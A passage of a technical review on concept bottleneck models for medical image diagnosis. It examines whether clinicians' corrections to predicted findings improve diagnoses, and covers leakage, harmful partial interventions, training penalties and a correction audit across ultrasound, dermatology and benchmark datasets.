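| Neural network with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

So the same correct findings improved the diagnosis or made it worse, depending on how firmly the program entered them. Under the stricter rule for matching lumps to outlines, the edits raised the linear bottleneck model's score by 0.024, from 0.861 to 0.885. The paper's abstract gives a smaller increase of 0.009, from 0.876 to 0.885, because it starts from the score of the ordinary network without concepts under the same rule.

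Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, applied the design to children with suspected appendicitis. They used 1,709 ultrasound images of 579 patients. The children all came from one hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and experts extracted the ultrasound findings by hand, according to *Regensburg Pediatric Appendicitis*, a description of the data. A child may have several images, each showing a different part of the abdomen, so the researchers extended the bottleneck model to combine views. They also adapted it to incomplete concept sets. The extended model diagnosed appendicitis with an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as similar networks without concepts. This makes it a usable starting point for corrections, but the score does not measure how much corrections would improve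 diagnosis.

Some other results labeled "intervention" don't measure the benefit of an edit. *Beyond Explanation* measured its "post-intervention" ultrasound scores after further training of the model, so they don't isolate the effect of edits to individual scans. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) set confidently predicted concepts to zero, whether or not the predictions were correct. At the harshest setting, the diagnosis AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.702. This drop is good evidence that the model relies on its concepts, but a clinician would not make those edits.

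### How the simulation affects the gain

The program has the correct label for every finding, so it changes only the wrong predictions. A clinician has to find the errors first, and will miss some and introduce others. In the bottleneck model for skin lesions, about 6.6 of the 28 values were wrong in an average edited case. If a dermatologist reviewed all 28 and misjudged 10% of them, 2.8 values would still be wrong, including some the model had originally predicted correctly. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 concepts raised accuracy to 82.8%, but deliberately wrong edits made the diagnoses worse. Tests with perfect error-finding therefore overstate the gain a clinician would achieve. They also understate the work involved, because the figure of 2.26 edits per case leaves out the time spent checking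 statements that turned out to be right.

The breast ultrasound result also depends on this knowledge in another way. A radiologist who marks a margin as spiculated would normally enter a value close to 1, which resembles the maximal correction that lowered AUROC. To reproduce the minimal correction, the interface would have to convert the radiologist's "yes" to 0.51 and leave the prediction unchanged whenever the radiologist already agreed with it. Such an interface could be built, but the gain of 0.022 applies to it and not to the more familiar kind with "present" and "absent" buttons.

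**The corrections come from the people who labelled the training data.** In Bunnell and colleagues' study, a single radiologist labelled both the training images and the test images that supplied the corrections, so the model had already learned how that radiologist's descriptions relate to cancer. A radiologist who draws the line between circumscribed and indistinct margins differently would enter different values, and the model would treat them as if they came from the first radiologist. A second radiologist read some of the images, and the two radiologists' agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for margin but only 0.31 for posterior features. Using one radiologist for both sets therefore probably inflates the gain too, compared with what other radiologists would see. The problem is worse in the nodule experiment, where radiologists' opinions also supplied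 the diagnosis.

**Some programs edit only misdiagnosed cases**, including the one in the skin lesion test. An edit can't reduce accuracy if the diagnosis is already wrong, so the test leaves out every case that an edit could have made worse. NeRD diagnosed 319 of the 395 lesions correctly before the edits. If the program had corrected findings in those cases too, some of the diagnoses might have changed from right to wrong. Just 20 such changes, or 6.3% of the 319, would have cancelled the whole gain.

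Yang and colleagues compare their procedure to a clinic where doctors review only flagged, high-risk cases. But a clinic would have to flag cases without knowing the true diagnosis, for instance by the model's uncertainty, and would flag some that the model had right. The task also has only two possible answers, so anyone who knew that "not melanoma" was wrong could correct it to "melanoma" without editing any findings.

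**The order of the edits can depend on hindsight.** *TRACE* illustrates this with a model that compares two brain scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and sorts the response to treatment into four categories. The model's concepts include the tumour's size on each scan and the percentage change in size. The data contained 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients, and the score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four categories.

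Without edits, the model scored 0.477. When the program corrected the most helpful concepts first, the average score over one to eight edits was 0.576. When it corrected them in random order, the average was 0.392, and the model did worse than without edits after more than two corrections. The researchers found the helpful order by measuring how much each correction improved the score on the test patients themselves. Each round of testing had only about 72 pairs, and some categories had only a handful of cases, so a few patients could determine which concept came first. A neurologist reading a new scan has no such ranking. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem with the knee X-rays by choosing the order on separate validation data.

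**Researchers sometimes exclude doubtful cases.** Bunnell and colleagues excluded 172 images because the radiologist was unsure where the lump was or how to describe it. Ma and Gilhuijs excluded nodules with a median suspicion score of 3, the middle of the scale. This is reasonable, because a doubtful label is a poor standard to measure against. But clinicians are most likely to want help with these cases, and most likely to enter a wrong correction, so results from the remaining cases are too favourable.

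Simulated correction can also underestimate what a clinician would add. Stored labels contain mistakes, and the program copies them even when the model was right. In *TRACE*, the "correct" tumour measurements came from outlines drawn by software, and a neuroradiologist might well improve on those. The program in the breast and lung study also left correctly predicted findings unchanged, whereas a radiologist could confirm a finding predicted at, for example, 0.6 and raise it to 1. If the head handles such values well, these confirmations could improve the diagnosis.

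## Why a correct edit can make the diagnosis worse

### Two errors that cancel

An encoder can make two mistakes on the same scan that offset each other, and a radiologist who fixes only one of them makes the diagnosis worse. For example, a hypothetical ultrasound model has a bias of −1.5 and gives a weight of 3 to each of two findings, spiculated margin and shadowing. The lump is a cancer with shadowing but no spiculated margin, and the encoder reports a spiculated margin but no shadowing.

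| What the radiologist corrects | Spiculated margin | Shadowing | Logit | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Margin only | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Shadowing only | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The radiologist correctly removes the spiculated margin, but with a cut-off of 0.5 this changes the diagnosis from malignant to benign, and log loss rises from 0.20 to 1.70. The head is working as intended, and its predicted probability of malignancy returns to 0.82 once the radiologist adds the shadowing. A radiologist who added the shadowing first would never see the wrong diagnosis.

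One scan like this is little evidence about the average patient. If the encoder's errors on the two findings are unrelated, correcting either one should usually help more patients than it harms. A correction can make diagnoses worse on average if the errors tend to occur together, for instance because the encoder often confuses the two findings. This can also happen if the head has learned to rely on information in the predicted values that a correction removes, which is more likely when the list of findings is incomplete.

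### Findings that the list leaves out

A concept set is complete if the image adds nothing about the diagnosis once the true findings are known:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 0.$$

Here $Y$ is the diagnosis, $X$ the image and $C$ the true findings. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and the bar means "for somebody who already knows $C$". If the value is above zero, the set of findings is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete sets are the normal case, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every finding a task will need.

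With real images, researchers rarely know which concepts a set is missing. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built an artificial task where the missing concepts are known. Their software draws robots of two types. They chose a rule that sets each robot's type from its body parts, mainly whether its feet are pointy or flat. The feet come in ten shapes, but only six appear in the training images. A developer who wrote concepts by looking at those images would list six foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have feet that match none of the six.

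Correcting every concept on this list raised the bottleneck model's accuracy from 78% to 86%, but an ordinary network reached 88% without corrections. The shortfall came mostly from the robots with unfamiliar feet, because a person can't correct a finding that isn't on the list. The fully corrected model classified 77% of these robots correctly, against 92% of the others. When the researchers replaced the six foot shapes with a single concept for pointy or flat feet, the figures were 91% and 93%.

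Three more elaborate designs, which also pass image information to the head, did not beat the ordinary network either. In one of them, the numbers that reached the head contained the missing foot shape, since a probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on the familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and the head, which was also trained on familiar feet, made little use of the information.

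### How extra information gets into a finding

When the concept set is incomplete, a network trained to get the diagnosis right can do better by passing the missing information to the head in another way, such as through the concept values themselves. Suppose two lumps both have spiculated margins, but one also looks malignant in ways the concept set doesn't cover. The encoder might give "spiculated margin" a value of 0.95 for that lump and 0.6 for the other. Both values are correct with a cut-off of 0.5, but the head can learn that 0.95 means a more dangerous lump. If a radiologist confirms both findings, both values become 1 and that difference is lost.

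This is called leakage, and researchers distinguish two forms. In task leakage, a predicted finding contains more information about the diagnosis than the true finding does, so $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, where $\hat{C}_i$ is the predicted value and $C_i$ the true one. In inter-concept leakage, a predicted finding contains more information about another finding than the two true findings contain about each other. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a paper on a severe form of lung failure, measured both. It cites earlier work in which the two measures correlated strongly with how well corrections worked. Its own model, which adds clinical context, had less inter-concept leakage than an ordinary bottleneck model and about the same task leakage.

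A low score on these measures does not guarantee that the diagnosis depends on the findings, though. In the robot study, one design scored almost zero on both measures because it made its uncorrected predictions directly from the image and hardly needed its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training goal. Ordinary training rewards each concept value for containing all the information about its finding but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire image and still meet the goal. The paper proposes an extra penalty that pulls the raw score towards 3 when the finding is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Two lumps with the same finding then get nearly the same score, which leaves little room for other information.

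Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrated leakage by having a program replace their models' concept scores with the same scores rounded to present or absent, so that no finding changed. In a bottleneck model with concepts written by a language model, this lowered accuracy on the edited robots by 7.8 points, and entering the true values lowered it by the same amount. The damage evidently came from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values were. In a model trained on the true concept labels, rounding had no effect, and entering the true values raised accuracy on the edited robots by about 25 points.

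The researchers also tried true corrections on Derm7pt, the skin lesion collection from the NeRD test. They compared a model trained on clinicians' labels for seven findings with one trained on labels from software that matches images to words. The table gives the accuracy of the melanoma diagnosis.

| Source of the training labels | No edits | Up to 1 finding | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
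| Clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Software | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 68.8% |

The two models look equally accurate before any edits, so accuracy can't be used to predict that edits will improve one and damage the other. With software labels, correcting one or two findings does the most harm for the effort, and correcting all of them only returns the model to roughly where it started. The images and the clinicians' labels are real, but a program made the edits and the test did not include a second hospital. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to save money on labelling, because a dermatologist's corrections would make the cheaper-to-label model worse.

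### When a side channel clashes with an edit

Information can also reach the head through a side channel. At best, the side channel carries only what the findings lack, and an edit works as usual. But the encoder and the head are trained together, so how the head uses the side channel may come to depend on the *predicted* findings. An edit changes a finding but not the side channel, which can give the head a combination that may never have occurred in training, and its output can then be poor.

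### The argument that some leakage is benign

Almudévar and colleagues, like most researchers in the field so far, want to remove leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this is a mistake. If the findings don't contain enough information for the diagnosis, a model with no leakage can't be accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because it is easy to interpret. In one of his experiments, models identified 200 bird species from only 22 concepts. Before any corrections, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, and a model with a large side channel was right 73.3% of the time. The two models predicted the concepts themselves about equally well.

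He also points out that a leak-free model with an incomplete set of findings only partly explains its diagnoses too, since it lacks some of the evidence. He therefore sees no reason to prefer it to a more accurate model that leaks. He grants that leakage can make corrections useless, as it did in several models in his own experiments, but he argues that this isn't inevitable. He calls the harmless kind benign leakage. In a model with a separate side channel $R$, leakage has to meet two conditions to be benign.

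1. **Sufficiency.** The side channel contains whatever the image reveals about the diagnosis beyond the true findings: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$.
2. **Localisation.** The value that a clinician overwrites carries the information about its own finding: $I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid R, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$, where $-i$ means all findings except finding $i$.

The second condition fails if, for example, the side channel contains its own copy of the margin. The margin value then gives the head almost no new information, and a radiologist who overwrites that value leaves the copy in the side channel unchanged.

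To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training goal that measures how wrong the diagnosis is after somebody has corrected every finding:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c, r),\, y\big)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the list of true findings, $r$ is the output of the side channel, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training cases. He proves that minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency if the head is flexible enough and an edit does not change the side channel. He has no such proof for localisation, but he expects it to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and it is simpler to use the true finding where it is than to encode it again elsewhere.

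His evidence for this is indirect. He took an ordinary network that had not been trained on concepts, picked 22 of its internal values and trained it with $L_{\text{int}}$ as if those values were findings. The network began to respond properly to corrections, and the 22 values came to match the real bird features with an average AUROC of 0.81. He also compared which inputs the head weights most heavily for each species. The model with the side channel shared 4.3 of its top five inputs with the leak-free model, which is about as close as one could expect, since two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, the overlap was only 2.0. The penalty that Marcou and colleagues used on their oversized side channel works similarly.

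The argument is persuasive about accuracy but weaker on whether a clinician can trust a single edit, because $L_{\text{int}}$ covers only cases in which someone has corrected every finding. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not address the concern that leakage may do more damage on unfamiliar images.

### A proof that the two conditions are not enough

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, replied in October 2026. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's authors, so the reply refines his proposal more than it attacks it. It starts with a definition. Let $S$ be the set of findings that somebody corrects, and $\bar{L}(S)$ the model's average loss afterwards, with the side channel held fixed. The intervention harm of correcting $S$ is

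$$\eta(S) = \bar{L}(S) - \bar{L}(\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no corrections. Correcting $S$ is harmful if $\eta(S)$ is above zero. If $S$ contains every finding, $\eta(S)$ is the harm of full correction, and otherwise it is the harm of a partial correction. Because $\eta(S)$ is a net average, a correction can count as safe even though it makes the diagnosis worse for some patients.

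The paper proves that correct edits can do unlimited harm even when a model satisfies localisation exactly and comes as close to sufficiency as one likes. The proof is an example with one listed finding $C$ and one unlisted factor $U$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model has to predict $Y = C + 10U$. The encoder gets $C$ wrong 1% of the time. The side channel stores 1 if $U$ differs from the *predicted* finding and 0 if the two are the same. The head can work out $U$ from the predicted finding and the side channel.

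Suppose $C$ and $U$ are both 1, so the right answer is 11, but the encoder predicts 0 for the finding. The side channel stores 1, meaning that the predicted finding and $U$ are different. The head therefore computes $U$ as 1 and outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects the finding to 1, the side channel still holds "different", because that comparison used the old value. The head now computes $U$ as 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10. Over all cases, such corrections raise the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

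In this example, the side channel lacks only about 8% of the information about $U$. That gap shrinks further if the encoder errs less often, and the harm grows without limit as the 10 is increased.

The example shows that a correct edit can do harm, but not how often a trained network would store a comparison like this one. The harm is unlimited only because the score can grow without limit. Espinosa Zarlenga also conceded in his original paper that the two conditions describe only what the head receives, and that a badly trained head may still misuse it. Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ would expose the harm in this example, because the model has only one finding and correcting it is a full correction. The training would then push the side channel towards storing $U$ directly. The more practical worry is about models with many findings, where a clinician corrects two or three and $L_{\text{int}}$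 does not directly constrain the result.

### Training against harmful steps

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, which looks at corrections one at a time. Let $\hat{c}^{(S)}$ be the list of findings after somebody has corrected those in $S$, and $i$ the next finding to correct. The term is

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\; L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}^{(S \cup \{i\})}, r),\, y\big) - L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}^{(S)}, r),\, y\big)\Big)\Big].$$

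It is zero for any step that leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it, and otherwise equals the increase. The full training goal is

$$L = L_Y + \lambda_c L_C + \lambda_{\text{int}} L_{\text{int}} + \lambda_{\text{mono}} L_{\text{mono}},$$

where the $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. There are far too many possible steps to check them all, so the software samples a few at random for each batch of images. The penalty can change the side channel and the head, but the researchers block it from changing the predicted findings. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the penalty by describing the image less accurately.

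The two cancelling errors from the start of this section show how the terms differ. $L_{\text{int}}$ counts only the log loss on the fully corrected scan, which is 0.20. $L_{\text{mono}}$ adds 1.50 for removing the spiculated margin first. In the other order, the loss drops to 0.01 and then returns to 0.20, and $L_{\text{mono}}$ adds 0.19 for the second step even though the loss never exceeds its starting value. The penalty can therefore also discourage a model from responding to useful edits, and Lai and colleagues found that lower harm can come with less help.

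The researchers first tried both terms on artificial data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen unknown ones. Five concepts allow only 32 sets of corrections and 120 orders for making them, so the researchers could test every one. Without either term, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. $L_{\text{int}}$ made full correction beneficial on average, but some partial corrections were still harmful. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. On its own, $L_{\text{mono}}$ was less effective than $L_{\text{int}}$ at preventing harm from full correction. Corrections did harm more often when the answer depended more on unknown concepts, but the worst partial harm did not grow.

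The larger experiment used the bird photographs, with 200 species and 312 labelled features. The researchers drew up 80 sets of 50 concepts, some much more informative about the species than others. For each set they trained three models, all with a side channel. A program then corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for all three models. An order counted as harmful if the average log loss rose above its starting value at any point before the last correction.

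| | Neither term | $L_{\text{int}}$ | $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log loss after full correction | +0.0198 | −0.0019 | Not listed here |
| Worst partial harm, averaged over the sets | Not listed here | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful state | Not listed here | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy before corrections | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |

Without the training term for full correction or the penalty on harmful steps, correcting all 50 concepts would on average have left the model's predictions slightly worse than correcting none. Training for full correction fixed that, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state. The penalty reduced this to 51.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. Harm was also greater when the concept set was less informative about the species, even though all sets were the same size.

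The 91.2% exaggerates the problem because the researchers counted any rise in log loss above 0.00000001. The typical worst harm of 0.0054 is about equivalent to the probability of the right species falling from 50% to 49.7%, which nobody would notice on a screen. However, 0.0054 is an average over 2,374 test photographs, so individual images could have changed much more in either direction.

All of this evidence comes from birds and artificial data, with no medical images, clinicians or second hospital. The random order of corrections is also unrealistic, a limitation the paper acknowledges, since a radiologist would probably start with the findings that look most obviously wrong. Medical concept sets are often short, which makes corrections easier to test than they are for birds. An ultrasound model with five yes-or-no descriptors has 32 possible sets of corrections, the same number as the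 artificial data, so its developers could check them all before a radiologist uses it.

Partial corrections lowered accuracy more visibly in the robot study. One design predicts the robot's type from the image until somebody makes a correction, and from the concepts after that. With a complete set of foot concepts and perfect corrections, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% when the program could correct only one concept per robot, and rose to 91.0% when it could correct all of them. The first correction switched the model to predicting from concepts that still included its other mistakes.

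### How a sensible constraint can block corrections

Developers sometimes build medical knowledge into the head by fixing the sign of a weight so that, for example, a suspicious finding can never lower the probability of cancer. Skirzyński and colleagues used their robots to show how this can go wrong. Under their rule, knees count against one of the two types, so the true weight is negative. But the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the encoder could detect knees no better than chance. Since robots of both types can have knees, a developer might reasonably decide that the weight shouldn't be negative. With that constraint, the weight was zero after training.

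The constraint made corrections less effective, but the usual checks did not show this. Accuracy in training was 91.5% with the constraint and 93.0% without it. On test robots, the constrained model did better before any corrections because it no longer relied on guesses about knees. After the program corrected every concept, the constrained model had gained only 1 to 2 percentage points and the unconstrained model about 8, which put the unconstrained model ahead.

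An edit changes the logit in proportion to the finding's weight, so editing a finding with zero weight changes nothing, however wrong the prediction was. Knees most needed a person's correction, because someone with a sharper picture could see them but the encoder could not detect them. A hospital that drops a finding because its encoder predicts it badly may also lose the benefit of correcting it, and comparing accuracy before corrections would even favour dropping it.

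An imperfect helper's usefulness also depended on its answers about knees. The researchers compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that was right about as often overall but only guessed at knees. The expert's answers gave the unconstrained model 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's gave it 11%. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the two results changed places.

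## How to tell whether a model makes good use of corrections

Training a model against harmful steps reduces harm, but a model can also avoid harm by ignoring every correction, and a harm score can't distinguish the two. In November 2026, Lai and colleagues proposed a correction audit, which measures how much corrections help, how much they hurt, and how good the predictions were before any correction.

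### Harm, useful gain and the starting point

Suppose a correction changes the log loss on one image by $\Delta$. A positive $\Delta$ means the diagnosis got worse. Lai and colleagues average the increases and the decreases separately over all images and corrections:

$$H = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, \Delta)], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, -\Delta)].$$

$H$ is the harm and $G$ the useful gain. Every $\Delta$ equals $\max(0,\Delta) - \max(0,-\Delta)$, because one of the two terms is always zero. Taking the average of both sides gives

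$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before correction} + H - G.$$

Verghese and colleagues defined intervention harm as the net figure, $H - G$. If a correction raises the loss by 0.3 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the net figure is zero, but $H$ and $G$ are both 0.15.

The table shows three hypothetical models that receive the same two corrections, one on each of two scans. The middle columns give the probability of the true diagnosis before and after the correction.

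| Model | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Loss before | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.091 | 0.203 | 0.399 |
| B | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.59 | 0.511 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.503 |
| C | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.294 | 0.399 |

Model B does less than a tenth of the harm that model A does, but only because it hardly reacts to corrections, and its corrected predictions are clearly worse. Model C's corrected predictions are identical to model A's, and it does no harm and has the largest useful gain only because its predictions were worse before correction. Harm and useful gain can therefore both mislead unless one also knows the loss before correction.

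The audit deals with these two problems separately. To compare how two models respond to corrections, Lai and colleagues give both the same starting prediction by taking one model's uncorrected logit and adding the change that each model computes for a correction. They also multiply each model's changes by a fixed number, chosen so that both models do equal harm on separate data. If the difference between the models then disappears, it came only from one model responding less. Finally, they compare the models with each starting from its own prediction, as it would in a hospital.

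### The breast ultrasound experiment

Lai and colleagues used a private hospital collection of breast ultrasound images (Private250) and two public ones, BUSI647 and BUS-BRA. According to *CMT-BUSNet*, a 2026 paper on outlining breast tumours, BUS-BRA comes from the National Cancer Institute in Rio de Janeiro, while BUSI comes from Egypt and was collected with a different device and by different operators. The images therefore reflect real differences between hospitals, but a program made all the corrections by copying expert labels.

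The concepts were the six BI-RADS descriptors, coded as 24 yes-or-no values. The models represent each value with 16 numbers that depend on the image, so the effect of a correction can vary from scan to scan.

The researchers compared two training objectives. Both compute the diagnosis loss after different sets of corrections to a training image's findings. Average-case training minimises the average of these losses, and worst-case training minimises the largest. Worst-case training seems safer when a clinician may correct any combination of findings.

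The researchers trained models on each of the three collections, each pair and all three together, which makes seven combinations. With two objectives, four data splits and six random starting points, this produced 336 models. They tested every model on all three collections, which gave 21 comparisons between the objectives. The program tried all 62 ways of correcting at least one but not all of the six descriptors, and both models in a comparison started from the average-case model's prediction.

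The table shows results for models trained and tested on a single collection. In the harm and gain columns, the average-case figure comes first and the worst-case figure second.

| Collection | Harm | Fall in harm | Useful gain | Fall in useful gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0216, 0.0135 | 0.0081 | 0.0427, 0.0254 | 0.0173 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0553, 0.0351 | 0.0202 | 0.1129, 0.0739 | 0.0390 |
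| BUS-BRA | 0.1013, 0.0622 | 0.0390 | 0.2187, 0.1456 | 0.0731 |

Worst-case training reduced harm on every collection, but it reduced useful gain by about twice as much. Corrections still helped on balance under both objectives, but worst-case training made the net improvement 44% smaller on Private250, 33% smaller on BUSI647 and 29% smaller on BUS-BRA.

In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more, and it raised the corrected log loss by 0.009 to 0.179. The 95% interval for this increase was above zero in each comparison.

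This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparisons share images and models. The intervals also don't account for random variation in training. For models trained on Private250 and tested on BUSI647, log loss increased by an average of 0.140 (interval 0.121 to 0.162), but two of the six random starting points gave the opposite result. The researchers also calculated intervals that include this variation for the six comparisons without Private250, and all six intervals were above zero.

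A developer who used harm to choose between the models would have picked worse ones. In a further, exploratory test, the program corrected two descriptors per case, again from a shared start. On Private250, with a linear head, the models selected for low harm rescued 1.59% of all cases, turning a wrong diagnosis into a right one. The models selected for low log loss after correction rescued 3.18%. They also spoiled slightly more right diagnoses, 0.67% of cases against 0.50%, but their accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.7%, while that of the low-harm models rose to only 92.3%. The low-harm models also rescued fewer cases on the two public collections.

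### How far the ultrasound result goes

The encoders predicted descriptors poorly. On BUS-BRA, the average-case model was less accurate for every descriptor than always guessing the most common value. It predicted the exact margin pattern in 27% of cases, while always guessing the most common pattern would have been right in 60%.

The main result depends on how many descriptors the average-case model had right. Lai and colleagues split the BUS-BRA cases by this number. Worst-case training raised the log loss after correction by 0.141 in the group with few correct descriptors and by 0.024 in the middle group. Among the 31% of cases with the best predictions, the difference was −0.011, which was too small to distinguish from zero. BUSI647 showed the same pattern. With a better encoder, the disadvantage of worst-case training might disappear.

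**A weaker response explains only part of the difference.** In models with a linear head, the response to a correction was on average about 0.59 times as large after worst-case training as after average-case training. When the researchers scaled both models to equal harm, the average-case models still had lower corrected log loss on both public collections, except when the permitted harm was very small. With a small neural network as the head, there was no clear difference on BUS-BRA.

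**The shared start compares how models respond to corrections, not how well the finished models perform.** When the researchers instead started the BUS-BRA models with a neural network head from the worst-case model's prediction, worst-case training did better. When they repeated the selection test with each model's own starting prediction, choosing by harm raised the corrected log loss by 0.060 on BUS-BRA with a linear head, but 0.055 of that increase existed before any correction. The result was unclear on the other two collections. A hospital choosing between finished models would therefore learn more from the log loss before and after correction than from the 21 comparisons.

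A model can do better than another after corrections mainly because its uncorrected predictions were better. IntCEM, which is trained to expect corrections, had an uncorrected log loss of 0.68 on BUS-BRA, against 0.98 for a matched model without that training. After corrections, IntCEM's log loss was 0.31 lower than the matched model's, and nearly all of that advantage came from its better uncorrected predictions. When both models started from the matched model's prediction, IntCEM made less use of the corrections.

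**The independent test is inconclusive.** The researchers set aside 146 BUS-BRA cases and used them for one comparison, with both models scaled to equal harm. Worst-case training raised the corrected log loss by 0.0083 (95% interval −0.0014 to 0.0206), which agrees with the main result but is also compatible with no difference. All the other ultrasound results come from data the researchers had used during development.

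**BUSI647 has faulty images.** In a *Letter to the Editor* (2023), Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek reported duplicates in the original collection, images of the armpit, and eight cases in which the same lesion appeared as both benign and malignant. By their count, removing all the problem images would leave 457 of the 647 benign and malignant ones. Duplicates can end up in both the training and the test data and make a model look better than it is. It is unclear whether the duplicates help one training objective more than the other.

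### What the tests across collections measure

In nine of the 21 comparisons, the models were tested on a collection that wasn't used to train them, which is the closest the experiment comes to moving a model to another hospital. But comparing two training objectives doesn't show whether corrections help there at all, since corrections could make both models worse.

The absolute figures are in the appendix to Lai and colleagues' paper. Here they are for average-case training.

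| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC before correction | Harm | Useful gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | BUSI647 | 0.526 | 0.0745 | 0.6082 |
| Private250 | BUS-BRA | 0.537 | 0.0858 | 0.5101 |
| BUSI647 | Private250 | 0.507 | 0.1102 | 0.4020 |
| BUSI647 | BUS-BRA | 0.629 | 0.0958 | 0.2489 |
| BUS-BRA | Private250 | 0.564 | 0.1188 | 0.4503 |
| BUS-BRA | BUSI647 | 0.727 | 0.1080 | 0.2264 |
| Private250 and BUSI647 | BUS-BRA | 0.603 | 0.1315 | 0.3970 |
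| Private250 and BUS-BRA | BUSI647 | 0.730 | 0.1163 | 0.2498 |
| BUSI647 and BUS-BRA | Private250 | 0.592 | 0.1485 | 0.4280 |

Useful gain exceeds harm in every row, and also with worst-case training, so correct edits lowered the average log loss on unfamiliar collections too. But a larger gain does not necessarily mean that a model uses corrections better. Models trained on Private250 had a net improvement of 0.021 on Private250 itself and 0.534 on BUSI647, about 25 times as much. The improvement was larger because their AUROC fell from 0.965 on Private250 to 0.526 on BUSI647, close to guessing, which left far more errors to correct.

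Lai and colleagues express this with an identity for log loss:

$$G - H = I(Y; C_S \mid X) + K_0 - K_1.$$

The first term is the information about the diagnosis that the true values of the corrected findings add to the image. $K_0$ measures how far the uncorrected predictions are from the best possible predictions based on the image. $K_1$ measures how far the corrected predictions are from the best possible predictions based on both the image and the true findings. If a new scanner makes the uncorrected predictions worse, $K_0$ rises, and so does the net gain, even if the corrected predictions are no better than before.

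The researchers don't describe these results as successful transfer to another hospital. They report AUROC for these models only before correction, so it is unclear whether the corrected diagnoses would be good enough to use. The true findings are also informative without any model. On BUS-BRA, the margin alone has an AUROC of 0.80, higher than any uncorrected model in the table. Supplying the radiologist's findings could therefore greatly improve the diagnoses of a model that has learned almost nothing useful about the new hospital's images. Both public collections also used the same labelling rules, so the experiment leaves out most of the differences in how hospitals describe a lump.

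### The harm penalty on bird photographs

Lai and colleagues also audited the penalty on harmful steps that Verghese and colleagues had tested on bird photographs. They followed the original method with 80 newly drawn sets of 50 concepts, and compared models trained for full correction with and without the penalty. The audit involved no clinicians or medical images.

The original result held up. The penalty reduced the worst partial harm in all 80 sets and cut the share of correction orders with a harmful state by 39.5 percentage points. Accuracy before correction fell by only 0.06 points. But the penalty also raised log loss in all 80 sets, whether the program had corrected none, some or all of the concepts. Verghese and colleagues had not reported this comparison.

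Both findings can be true because harm is measured as the rise from each model's own log loss before correction. At the points of worst harm, the penalised models' log loss was 0.0111 higher than the other models' before correction and 0.0069 higher afterwards, so their worst harm was 0.0111 − 0.0069 = 0.0042 lower. Adjusting the models' overall confidence on validation data removed the difference after correction, but the penalised models' log loss before correction was still 0.0049 higher.

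These differences are tiny, but so is the reduction in harm, so the cost can't be dismissed while the benefit counts.

To isolate the response to corrections, the researchers then gave models with and without the penalty identical uncorrected predictions. The penalised models did 8.5% as much harm on the first correction, but kept only 9.3% of the useful gain. When the researchers scaled both kinds of model to equal harm, the models' average harm, useful gain and log loss agreed to within 0.0005.

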